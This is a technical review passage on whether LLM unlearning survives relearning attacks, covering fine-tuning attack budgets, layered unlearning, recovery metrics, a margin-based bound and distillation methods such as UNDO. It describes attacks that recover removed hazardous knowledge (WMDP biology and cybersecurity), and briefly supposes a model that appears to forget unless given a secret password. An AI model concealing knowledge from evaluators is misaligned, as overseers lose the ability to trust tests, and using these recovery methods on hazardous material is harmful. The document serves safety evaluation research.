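The format of the attack text also matters. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, compared multiple-choice questions with plain text on the same facts while testing a defence against retraining on T. They suspect that ordinary unlearning installs a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so that training on any part of the set restores the rest. Their defence divides the forget set into parts A, B and C. It first removes A while training the model to keep B and C, then removes A and B while keeping C, and finally removes all three. They hope this leaves several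 separate mechanisms, so that an attacker who has C will disable only some of them.

The table shows accuracy on A, in percent, after an attack with B and C. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Dataset and method | Attack with multiple-choice questions | Attack with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, RMU | 43 | 54 |
| WMDP, layered RMU | 34 | 47 |
| WMDP, SimNPO | 52 | 56 |
| WMDP, layered SimNPO | 44 | 47 |
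| MMLU, RMU | 52 | 65 |
| MMLU, layered RMU | 32 | 55 |
| Years, RMU | 62 | 59 |
| Years, layered RMU | 43 | 32 |

On MMLU, layering cut accuracy after the attack by 20 points when the attack used only multiple-choice questions, but by half as much when it used plain text. Across all their attacks on WMDP with three parts, Qian and colleagues report that plain text raised RMU's accuracy by 5 points on average, and layered RMU's by 10 when the attacker had later parts and the test covered earlier ones. They call plain text the stronger attack.

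The claim that retraining on plain text works better than retraining on questions is too general. On Years, plain text did no better against RMU and clearly worse against the layered version. Deeb and Roger also tried plain text and found that multiple-choice questions recovered the most, provided that the model trained on the whole question and answer, not just the answer letter. Some of the disagreement may come from tuning, since Qian and colleagues ran every attack at one learning rate, and the best rate for plain text may not be the best for questions.

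Another possible explanation is that the prose contains more information than the questions. In Deeb and Roger's examples, the plain-text versions of WMDP questions add explanations that the questions lack, while those of Years questions state little beyond the date. If Qian and colleagues' texts are similar, the extra sentences could help with neighbouring facts in WMDP but not in Years, which would match the table. Training a reference model on the same prose would show how much of the gain is new learning. Without that comparison, it makes sense to include both formats in the attacker's search and keep whichever recovers more.

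### How hard the attacker has to try

Training on T can fail, like any other attack, because the tester gave up too soon. Roger thinks this is a smaller problem for fine-tuning than for jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Finding a good jailbreak can be slow and frustrating. He thinks attackers can achieve a lot with little effort by fine-tuning, and that defenders find it much harder to patch these attacks one at a time. A modest search should therefore expose most hidden knowledge.

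Most results support him. Six learning rates were enough to recover at least 88% on every pretrained dataset. The 200-step attacks in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* undid all three methods tested. Even RepNoise, which is designed specifically to resist fine-tuning, failed when Deeb and Roger searched a longer list of learning rates and training lengths. After the attack, the defended model did as well as the original did after the same training.

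But RepNoise also shows that the standard search isn't always enough, and Deeb and Roger accept that defences of this kind need an extensive search. TAR shows this more clearly, because a modest search without the long warm-up that Qi and colleagues used could easily have made the knowledge seem gone. Roger advises testing such defences with at least the basic variations of fine-tuning that broke earlier ones. This is reasonable, but the test then depends on what earlier attackers happened to discover.

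His argument also depends on defences staying weak. He describes a developer who makes a model appear to forget something unless the prompt contains a secret password. The knowledge would still be in the weights. But if the model also resisted fine-tuning, training on T might recover nothing, and the test would wrongly suggest that the knowledge was gone. At present fine-tuning would probably recover the knowledge, but a failed attack will be weaker evidence of unlearning as defences improve.

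A newer method may be close to that point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the split on Llama-3.1-8B with cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered accuracy to 28.7%, and training on T brought it back to 54.6%. With the best combination of methods, training on T raised accuracy from 25.9% to only 31.6%, and the MMLU score for general knowledge stayed within half a point of the original model's. By this test, the combination removed nearly all of the targeted knowledge.

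Their own theory gives a reason to keep attacking. They analyse the model's internal signals as a sum of directions, a few of which carry most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes those few, and relearning quickly changes them back. Their method aims at the minor directions instead. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attack reverses along a direction is

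1 − exp(−c × σ² × steps)

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variation takes a hundred times as many steps to restore to the same degree. If ten steps reverse most of the damage from ordinary unlearning, 1,000 might be needed here. By this formula the knowledge would be slow to return, not gone.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that the attacker's updates along the minor directions tend to cancel out, so even unlimited training would not reliably reverse the change. Both arguments rest on approximations, and a much longer attack would test them. Because the facts in T and V share as little as possible, a tester could train for a hundred times as many steps, widen the search, and still treat a large rise on V as evidence that the knowledge had never been removed.

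## Small fixed attacks used to rank unlearning methods

Searching for the best attack on every model takes a lot of compute, so papers that compare many unlearning methods often run the same short attack on each unlearned model instead and rank the methods by how much knowledge comes back. Ataee and Triantafillou used the modest attack described in the first section to test 11 methods on four models. One run for each pair of method and model made 44 runs, whereas forty trials for each pair would have taken 1,760.

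The paper's attacker uses LoRA to train on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes in batches of four. This takes about 63 steps, well below the paper's cap of 500. The learning rate peaks at 10⁻⁵ and then declines. If the documents are no longer than the 768 tokens allowed during unlearning, one attack processes at most 192,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the number in the hypothetical 1,000-step attack from the first section.

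Ataee and Triantafillou defend the small budget by arguing that a relearning attack is supposed to need few resources. When the attack uses little data and few steps, the result should show how easily the forgotten behaviour returns rather than how much compute went into retrieving it. They took their learning rate from the low end of the range in earlier work. They accept that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claim only to rank the methods at this budget.

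### An attack that every method fails

Even that limited claim has problems. The table covers the five methods that clearly lowered the WMDP score of Llama-3.1-8B without badly damaging the model. Accuracies are percentages averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The original model scored 57.0. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Method | Before attack | After attack | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
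| DPO | 51.7 | 57.6 | 5.9 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 56.2 | 15.9 |
| SimNPO | 38.8 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| RMU | 29.4 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3 | 56.5 | 30.2 |

All five models ended within a point of the original. The order in the last column therefore only reflects the order in the first column of scores. DPO regained the least because it had unlearned the least. The attack restored about 95% or more of what each model had lost, so it gives no reason to call any of these methods more robust than another.

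The attack was too large to rank these five methods, even though 63 steps looks small. A tester would need a budget at which some of them still resist the attack, perhaps ten steps.

The ranking also changes with the model. Adaptive RMU regained the most on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 points on Zephyr-7B, where RMU regained 27.8. With the same unlearning settings, Adaptive RMU had lowered Zephyr's biology score only from 64.5% to 63.9%, so there was almost nothing to recover.

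Ataee and Triantafillou also propose a measure of how much unlearning alters the weights' sensitivity to the forget text. They report a correlation of 0.76 between this measure and recovery among the eight models that had not collapsed. Three of those eight had hardly changed and had nothing to regain. Among the five in the table, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.3. The measure seems useful for distinguishing methods that changed the model from those that hardly did, but there is little sign that it predicts robustness beyond that.

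*Distance Is Not Enough* has a more extreme example of how points regained can mislead. The team added random noise to many of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and then fine-tuned it on retain data. During the attack, this model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell by 2.7 points, while that of a model treated with the team's own unlearning method fell by 1.2. Measured by points regained, random noise was therefore more robust than the team's method. But the noisy model had scored 56.2% before the attack, against 58.3% for the original, so it had forgotten almost nothing, and the team rightly calls its robustness vacuous.

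The models that collapsed are harder to judge. Gradient ascent reduced both Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr to guessing, but the same attack recovered nothing on Llama and 16.5 points on Zephyr. A collapsed model may still contain the knowledge, and the failure of one small attack is weak evidence that a better one would also fail.

### Recovery curves that cross

Even if a tester finds a budget at which the methods differ, a longer attack could reverse their ranking. More training may recover more from every model, but the increase may differ between models.

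Take an invented case in which the original model scores 65% and two unlearned versions both score 28%. Method A has permanently removed 60% of the lost accuracy and hidden the rest in a way that is easy to undo. Method B has removed nothing, but the knowledge comes back slowly. After n steps of an attack, their scores are

A: 28 + 37 × 0.4 × (1 − exp(−n/20))

B: 28 + 37 × (1 − exp(−n/200))

| Steps | Method A | Method B |
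|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36.1% | 30.8% |
| 63 | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| 100 | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| 500 | 42.8% | 62.0% |
| 1,000 | 42.8% | 64.8% |

At 63 steps, method B looks better than method A by four points. The curves cross just after 100 steps, and by 500 B has lost nearly all of its protection while A's has hardly changed. The 63-step ranking is correct for an attacker who stops there, but wrong for a developer publishing the weights, because 500 steps still take very little compute.

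A small fixed attack therefore favours defences that slow relearning over defences that remove knowledge. This is a realistic concern. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula in the previous section, changes along minor directions would produce a curve much like B's. TAR failed at 1,000 steps, though its developers still defend its resistance at 500.

Changing the attack data can reverse a ranking too. *Distance Is Not Enough* ran three attacks on TOFU, each a single pass through its text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. It measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a model can complete an answer word for word after seeing only a little of it. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over forget sets of three sizes. The reference model was trained only on the retain set.

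| Method | Before attack | Retain data | Forget data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Reference model | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Of the four methods, RMU was the most robust to the attack using forget data alone and the least robust to the attack using both kinds of data. A test using only one of these attacks could have ranked it first or last.

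After the strongest attack, the reference model scored only 0.08, although the attack text included the forget set. One pass at this learning rate adds very little new knowledge to a model, so RMU's 0.76 must be almost entirely recovered knowledge.

The combined attack's strength is harder to explain. TOFU has 4,000 questions, and the forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 of them, so one pass through all the questions is 10 to 100 times as long as one pass through the forget set. Length alone can't explain the result, since the retain attack is nearly as long as the combined one and brought RMU back to only 0.12. But the forget-only attack might have done much better with as many steps. Running it for that long would show whether the retain text itself helps the attacker or only adds training steps.

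### Recording the whole curve

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, also use one small attack, but they track recovery as the attack proceeds. They propose CLReg, a training term that developers can add to existing unlearning methods to push a model's internal representations of the forget text away from those of the retain text. The attacker trains on 40 of the 400 questions in TOFU's forget set for 64 steps in batches of four, or a little over six passes, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

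They test the model at the start and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. At each point they take the probability p that it gives to the correct answers across the whole forget set, and convert it to

y = (p − p at the start of the attack) / (p of the original model − p at the start of the attack)

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. This avoids the main fault of counting points regained, because a method that unlearned little has a small gap, and closing all of it still counts as 1. The final measure is the area under the curve:

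recovery area = (½y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + y₄ + y₈ + y₁₆ + y₃₂ + ½y₆₄) / 7

where the subscripts are step counts. A lower area means slower recovery.

| Base method | Recovery area without CLReg | With CLReg |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, average of three runs | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gradient difference | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| NPO | 0.07 | 0.08 |

For SimNPO, the improvement appeared with all three random seeds. Tang and Khanna say that CLReg slows relearning rather than preventing it. Plain SimNPO closed 53% of the gap after 32 steps.

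NPO's low figure should be interpreted with more caution. In the paper's main experiments on the same model, which were separate runs, the answers meant to be forgotten still had a probability of about 0.36 after NPO, compared with 0.12 after SimNPO and 0.03 after gradient difference. NPO may have resisted the attack well, but it had also left more of the knowledge in place. The recovery area doesn't reflect this because it is measured from the point where unlearning stopped, so readers also need the starting score.

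Unlike a single end point, the area can distinguish a model that recovers at once from one that recovers only in the last few steps. It is also less likely to miss a temporary recovery, like the one Hu and colleagues saw disappear with further training.

However, the spacing of the tests weights the early steps heavily. The results at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps make up 57% of the total, and the result at 64 steps makes up only 7%. If the horizontal axis were the number of steps, those shares would be 18% and 25%. The spacing is much better suited to measuring how soon knowledge starts to return than how much a determined attacker eventually recovers.

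For the invented methods above, the area is 0.14 for A and 0.06 for B, while the end points at 64 steps are 0.38 and 0.27. The area therefore makes B look more than twice as resistant as A, even though B eventually lets everything come back. This is even further from the long-run ranking than the end-point result.

A tester could have seen from the curve that the attack stopped too early. Between 32 and 64 steps, the last interval, A's recovery rises only from 0.32 to 0.38, while B's nearly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.27. All eight values are more useful than the area, and publishing them requires no further tests.

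Tang and Khanna also varied the strength of CLReg. The lowest recovery area, 0.21, came at a weaker-than-standard setting, where the model's answers to forget-set questions were as coherent as plain SimNPO's. Damage to the model from unlearning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although there was only one run per setting. Such damage may have hindered the attack at the standard setting, where the answers became very repetitive.

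### Who gets the search

Tang and Khanna use the same attack on every model so that only the starting weights differ. If the attacks differed, a gap between two unlearning methods might come from the attacks rather than the methods.

The problem is that the developer's side of these experiments isn't fixed. After tuning each existing method, Tang and Khanna tried up to 20 combinations of settings for CLReg on each benchmark (five values of one parameter and two choices for each of two others), but used one combination for the attacker. *Distance Is Not Enough* tried ten pruning levels for its own method, FRP, which sets selected weights to zero, but took most settings for the competing methods from a standard software package.

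Two things can go wrong when developers search and attackers don't. The first is that a developer may choose a version that scored well by luck. The most resistant of 20 equally good versions will score on average about 1.9 standard deviations better than the typical one, by the same calculation as for the best of n attacks. Plain SimNPO's recovery area varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so selection alone could produce an apparent gain of 0.04. CLReg's gain of 0.10 is well above that, and Tang and Khanna don't say that they chose settings by their resistance to the attack.

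More seeds don't fix the second problem. A search that rewards resistance to one attack will find whatever stops that attack, including defenses that a slightly different attack would get around. Method B from the example shows how this might happen. Suppose that raising the learning rate tenfold makes the knowledge return ten times as fast, which should be roughly true if training stays stable. A developer who tests only at 10⁻⁵ would see B score 38.0% after 63 steps, with no way to know that it would score 63.4% at 10⁻⁴ with the same number of steps and the same compute.

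Ataee and Triantafillou's learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is questionable for LoRA in any case. It is at or below the rates that the TAR team mostly used to train all the weights, and LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than that kind of training. The attack was strong enough for the five methods in the first table, but a better-tuned one might have recovered something from the models that stayed at chance.

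Choosing the defence's settings without looking at the attack removes part of the problem. The FRP team says it chose its pruning level before any attack, by matching the reference model's extraction strength while keeping the model reasonably useful. That is a good rule, but FRP is still designed against one kind of attacker, who fine-tunes on retain data alone. It prunes weights that are active on forgotten text but not on retained text, because such fine-tuning can barely change them. The team notes that this reasoning weakens when the attacker also has forget data, and tests that case too. In that test, FRP's extraction strength on the 3B model rose from 0.09 to 0.20, still lower than for any of the four methods in the table above.

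*Crossing the Margin Cliff* goes further in separating tuning from testing. Its method, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training applied after another unlearning method. The team chose the settings in a study of five base methods on a one-billion-parameter model, measuring recovery under the main test attack, LoRA training on 20 forget-set examples. They then kept those settings for larger models, other forget sets and a second benchmark. Margin Calibration lowered recovery in all 97 comparisons, which would be unlikely if it merely exploited some quirk of the small model.

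The team also varied the attack, using between 1 and 100 forget-set examples and training all the weights in some cases. One attack directly targeted the quantity the defence manipulates, and it did no better than ordinary relearning. The team still tested a list of attacks rather than searching for the strongest one, but a defence is much less likely to pass this test by accident than a test with one fixed attack.

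A ranking based only on how much forgotten information an attack recovers would miss any utility lost to the defence. Across 14 base methods on the smallest model, Margin Calibration reduced average text overlap with the correct answers after the attack from 0.41 to 0.18. But even before any attack, the models' average utility on TOFU, a combined score for performance outside the forget set, fell from 0.27 to 0.11. For RMU it fell to zero. The loss was mostly confined to TOFU, since MMLU scores stayed within three points for 11 of the 14 methods on the two larger models.

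### A bound in place of an attack

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* also offers a way to avoid choosing an attack. The bound introduced in the first section limits what any attacker can do with a given number of updates of a given size.

Δ is based on the margin, which is the logarithm of the correct token's probability minus the logarithm of its strongest competitor's probability. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the most likely wrong token 0.4, the margin is ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.7. For each answer in the forget set, the team takes the margin at the position where the model is most uncertain, then averages over the answers. Δ is the unlearned model's average minus that of a reference model that never saw the answers. A positive Δ means that the unlearned model still favours the right answers more than the reference model does. Before applying Margin Calibration,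 the team found a positive Δ in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size.

The attacker may make N updates to the weights, each of length at most ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the cap. Only the product ηH matters, so doubling η and halving H gives the same attacker. The bound adds three terms to the Δ before the attack: ηNGH for the slope of the margin, ½Lη²NH² for its curvature, and the constant c.

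G is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the region of weights that the attacker may reach. One update can therefore raise the margin by about G × ηH at most, and N updates by N times as much. Curvature means that the slope can increase during an update, and L measures how quickly. (Strictly, the slope term would be enough. If G is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, and the region has no gaps or dents, no path through it can climb faster. The curvature term only makes the bound looser.)

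The constant c accounts for the error from using a smooth approximation of the margin. The proof uses this approximation because the strongest competitor can switch suddenly from one word to another, which makes the margin itself awkward to differentiate. The error depends on the vocabulary size and is below 0.1 for Llama 3 with the team's choice of smoothing.

In an invented example, Δ is −30 before the attack, each update has a length of at most 0.01, G is 20, L is 100 and c is 0.1. Each step can then raise the margin by at most 0.2 + 0.005. The model is certain to stay below the reference model for 145 steps, or for 71 if the attacker doubles the learning rate.

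Within its limits, this is a much stronger kind of statement than any test result. The attacker faces the same difficulty and has the same number of steps whether it trains on arithmetic or the forget set, uses LoRA or trains all the weights, or runs one trial or a million.

The bound has considerable limits, though. It applies to an average, so some individual answers could come back while the average stays low. It also uses the same positions in each answer throughout, those where the model was most uncertain before the attack, although the attack may move the uncertainty elsewhere. The proof covers only the margin, and a low margin doesn't quite mean that the text is forgotten. Across the 14 methods, Δ and the text recovered after an attack were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on the smallest model and 0.78 on the largest.

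The guarantee also favors models that actively avoid the right answer over models that never learned it. A model that had never learned the material would have a Δ of about zero, where the bound guarantees nothing. To get a useful guarantee, a developer has to push the margin far below that level. Margin Calibration brought it to an average of −30.8 on the smallest model. At that level, the right word is typically some 20 trillion times less likely, relative to its strongest competitor, than in the reference model. The team admits that such unnaturally low confidence can reveal which texts the developer removed.

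The bound's largest practical weakness is its assumption that every update raises the margin at the rate G, the worst slope in the whole region. Real updates point in various directions and partly cancel. In measured attacks, the bound overstated the rise by one to two orders of magnitude. With a starting Δ of −30.8, it could therefore certify robustness only against attacks that would actually raise the margin by at most 0.3 to 3. The evidence for stronger attacks comes from experiments with up to 100 forget-set examples.

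## Unlearning by distillation: the same attack on a model that never learned the material

Margin Calibration and nearly all the other methods described so far adjust the weights that learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, copied the behaviour of an unlearned model into a new network instead. They built their own small models, so they could also train reference models without the forget material and attack those in the same way. (Their paper calls such a model an oracle and uses "reference model" for the original.)

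One experiment removes Korean from a model trained on English and Korean. The other removes multiplication and division from a model that can also add and subtract.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Pretraining of the original | 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean | about 100 million tokens of English and all four operations |
| Pretraining of the reference model | the English only | the same amount, with extra English replacing multiplication and division |
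| One attack trial | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |
| Trial as a share of the original's pretraining | 0.4% | 2% |

### Matching outputs is not enough

Many unlearning methods aim for a model whose outputs look like those of a reference model. Lee and colleagues tested what would happen if a method fully succeeded. They trained the original model to reproduce the reference model's predictions on both the retain and the forget text, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence

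divergence = sum over tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the reference model gives to v as the next token and q(v) is the probability from the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, and here it fell almost to zero.

Under attack, the original model still relearned Korean or multiplication much faster than the reference model. A randomly initialised network trained to match the same predictions relearned at about the reference model's pace. The difference therefore came from the starting weights, and testing answers alone could hardly have distinguished the original model from the randomly initialised one.

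This was an easy test for the randomly initialised network, though, because its teacher had never learned any Korean. In practice a developer has only an unlearned model, which may still contain the hidden knowledge, and a student distilled from it might acquire that knowledge too.

### Training a student on an unlearned teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues did it as follows:

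1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Create a network of the same design with random weights. This is the student.
3. Run the original pretraining text through both, including the Korean or the multiplication problems. Nobody has to label which text is which.
4. At each position, adjust the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.
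5. Continue for as many steps as the original pretraining took.

The three unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary on forget text. MaxEnt worked well as a first stage, cutting accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1% while lowering accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 88% to 80%.

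For all three methods and both tasks, the students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the reference model. The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the forget problems and only 62% of the ones it was supposed to keep, so the student had a worse model to imitate.

The likely explanation is that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. On Korean text, a MaxEnt teacher's predictions are close to uniform, and a student trained to match uniform predictions learns nothing about Korean. The teacher's weights may still contain everything needed to predict Korean well, but the student does not inherit them. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account, Bruce Lee adds that fine-tuning an unlearned model only has to reconnect inputs to machinery that is still intact, whereas a new student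 never developed that machinery.

Knowledge can still leak to the student through the teacher's predictions. In the discussion under *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the team gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. When a harmless sentence about the public one prompts the teacher to name a location, the teacher gives some probability to the secret location too, so the student learns both. Something similar happened when the team unlearned stories involving trees in a small story-writing model. The distilled student was vulnerable to relearning, although a model trained on filtered stories should not have been.

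Lee also supports his explanation with research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to the trait. Early experiments found this only when the two models started from the same weights, which would make a student with newly initialized weights safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found that shared starting weights aren't necessary. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that students can pick up more than simple preferences. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's word predictions for unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula.

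That transfer needed the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned the answer format and nothing else about the task. Lee and colleagues also distil on probabilities, which give their students more information than the words alone. But the teachers in the subliminal experiments used their trait openly when asked, while an unlearned teacher suppresses its skill, and nobody has shown that a suppressed skill transfers as easily. The attacks on the distilled students are better evidence than either theory.

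### How much the attack teaches by itself

Lee and colleagues gave the attacker the forget set and ten learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. (One of them put the number at nine in a later comment.) They scored each model every five steps and kept the score from the best learning rate at each point. The resulting curve slightly favours the attacker because it may combine points from different runs, but they used the same procedure for every model.

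They describe this attacker as significantly stronger than those in comparable papers. That isn't obvious from token counts, since the invented attack from the first section processed 33 million, but it is true relative to pretraining. As a fraction of pretraining, one trial on the language model was about 250 times as large as the invented attack, and one on the arithmetic model was more than 1,000 times as large.

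Models learn a good deal from an attack of this size. According to one of the authors, even the arithmetic reference model, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy under attack. This is unsurprising because the multiplication problems all use whole numbers from 1 to 20, which leaves only 400 pairs to learn, and the division problems reuse the same products. Multiplication and division made up a quarter of the attack text. Even with only one problem per training sequence, a trial would include nearly 1,900 multiplication and division problems, enough to cover most of the table.

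An unlearned model that climbs from 1% to 50% under an attack may have recovered nothing if the same attack also brings a model that never learned the material to 50%. Running the attack on such a reference model calibrates the budget by showing how much a model can learn from scratch within it.

The obvious correction is to subtract the reference model's score, but the result depends on how long the attack runs. Suppose a model secretly retains a share k of the problems, and the attack brings all of them back. Suppose it also teaches a share t of the problems that the model doesn't know. The score after the attack is

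score = k + (1 − k) × t

For the reference model, k is zero, so its score is t. The table applies this formula to an unlearned model that has kept 60% of the problems and a distilled one that has kept 10%. The numbers are invented, except for the 50% in the middle row.

| Attack | Reference model | Unlearned model | Distilled model | Unlearned minus reference | Distilled minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
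| Short | 5% | 62% | 14.5% | 57 points | 9.5 points |
| Like Lee and colleagues' | 50% | 80% | 55% | 30 points | 5 points |
| Very long | 95% | 98% | 95.5% | 3 points | 0.5 points |

The hidden knowledge is the same in every row, but the difference shrinks as the attack teaches more of what the model would have recovered anyway. Solving the formula for k corrects this:

k = (score − t) / (1 − t)

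In the middle row, the unlearned model gives (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%, and the distilled model gives 5/50, or 10%. The correction doesn't make the last row informative. With 400 test problems, the sampling error near 95% is about one point, so the half-point difference for the distilled model would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

A sensible budget is therefore large enough to bring back hidden knowledge but small enough that the reference model still scores low. Testers can find it by running the attack on both models for a long time and comparing their curves to see where the gap is widest. The formula assumes that hidden knowledge returns completely and that learning one product doesn't help with another. Neither assumption is quite right for arithmetic, so k is a rough estimate.

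Comparing final scores instead of gains also makes it harder to mistake recovered fluency for recovered knowledge. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) runs the same attack on TOFU against unlearned models and a reference model that never read about the forgotten authors, training on half of those authors and testing on the other half. After unlearning by gradient ascent, a one-billion-parameter model's output had no overlap with the right answers. The attack raised its overlap score to 0.29 and lowered the reference model's from 0.37 to 0.35. The unlearned model therefore still scored below the reference model after the attack, although comparing gains would suggest that it had recovered a lot of knowledge.

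That paper ranks methods by the absolute difference between the two final scores, so a score below the reference model's counts as just as bad as one above it. This makes sense for privacy, where an unusually low score can reveal what the developer removed. For hazardous knowledge, only a score above the reference model's is worrying.

### Adding noise before distilling

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

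starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α shrinks the old weights further and adds more noise, while β scales only the noise. The student starts as the unlearned model itself when α = 0, and as a new random network when α and β are both 1. Distillation then continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the pretraining text once.

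α matters far more than β. Shrinking the weights without any noise can also work, so the important thing is probably the damage and not the randomness.

The paper measures robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to the reference model:

robustness = (score of UNDO − score of unlearned model) / (score of reference model − score of unlearned model)

with all three scores taken after the attack. If the unlearned model ends at 80%, the reference model at 50% and the UNDO model at 65%, robustness is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 50%.

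More damage made the models more robust but took longer to repair. In the language task, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. With α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining text for language and 20% for arithmetic. Models trained with that setting were more robust after 40 and 500 attack steps than those from six other approaches, including RepNoise. At its strongest, UNDO matched the reference model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute needed to train from scratch.

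That last figure overstates the saving in compute, because the paper counts training steps and each distillation step also has to run the text through the teacher. By the formula from the first section, this adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. If the steps are otherwise equal, 60–80% of the steps takes about 80–107% of the operations. UNDO still needs far fewer labels, for only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, while filtering requires a person or classifier to judge all of it.

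There is also less reason to expect a lightly damaged student to lose all the knowledge suppressed in its teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises the theory of subliminal learning as predicting that a student will acquire its teacher's trait if it starts close enough to the teacher. An UNDO student with a small α starts close to its teacher and also inherits part of the suppressed knowledge.

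With UNDO, a tester can compare the defender's compute with the attacker's. For language with α = 0.6, the defender processes about 700 million tokens, roughly 85 times as many as one attack trial and 8 or 9 times as many as all ten. For arithmetic, the repair takes about as many tokens as the ten trials together. The defender only has to do this once, while each new attacker has to repeat the attack unless someone shares the attacked weights.

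The ratio would be much worse for the defender with a large model. If UNDO took 30% of pretraining for the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model, the defender would process 600 billion tokens against the attacker's 33 million. Using more compute also gives the defender only limited protection, because teaching a model a multiplication table from scratch takes little compute.

### Thirty per cent or one per cent

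In the LessWrong discussion, Fabien Roger, co-author of the test that retrains on some forgotten facts, called the UNDO results underwhelming. Reaching 50% on the scale above takes about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". He had hoped that 1% might give near-perfect robustness, and guessed that this might still be achievable by adding noise only where the unwanted knowledge is stored.

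One author agreed that targeted noise was promising but wouldn't treat 30% as a precise figure. The experiments compare noise levels with one another, and AI companies may have faster ways to distil. Some companies already distil their models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning beforehand would add little to the cost.

The researchers were surprised that full distillation took as many steps as pretraining. One of them guessed that distillation may have used an inefficient setting for the teacher's probabilities, or that the original models may have been undertrained. In the second case, pretraining from scratch would have been unusually short, so distillation seemed to need a lot of compute by comparison.

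The second guess is plausible. The arithmetic model was trained on about one token for every three parameters, and the language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Gemma-2-2B, the Google model that the team used for WMDP, has about two billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, or roughly 1,000 per parameter. If the amount of data needed for the repair depends mainly on model size, the 700 million tokens used to repair the language model, or seven per parameter, would correspond to 14 billion for Gemma. That is 0.7% of its pretraining data, which is close to what Roger hoped for.

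But a model that has learned more may also need more text to recover, and the only evidence on this is discouraging. The team repaired Gemma-2-2B with 300 million tokens, just 0.015% of the number used in its pretraining. The table shows its MMLU accuracy afterwards.

| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, where the small models did well, Gemma performed no better than chance, so the team used 0.25. This made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant on both biology and cybersecurity, against attacks that varied the text, its format and the learning rate and sometimes shrank the weights slightly before training. However, other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and lost MMLU accuracy, which the team attributes to the short repair. A budget of 1% would be 20 billion tokens, almost 70 times what they used,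 and they report no run of that size. Roger also noted that this experiment is missing, so neither his hope nor the 30% figure has been tested directly on a well-trained model.

Roger also doubted that unlearning adds much beyond filtering. He argued that RMU disturbs a model mainly on harmful text, so distilling an RMU model would be much like using a classifier to decide which text to skip. The authors replied that a student learns from the teacher's predictions rather than from the text, so an ordinary teacher can pass on forbidden facts even on harmless sentences. Roger thought, with about 60% confidence, that an RMU teacher would leak in the same places. Neither side had run the experiment.

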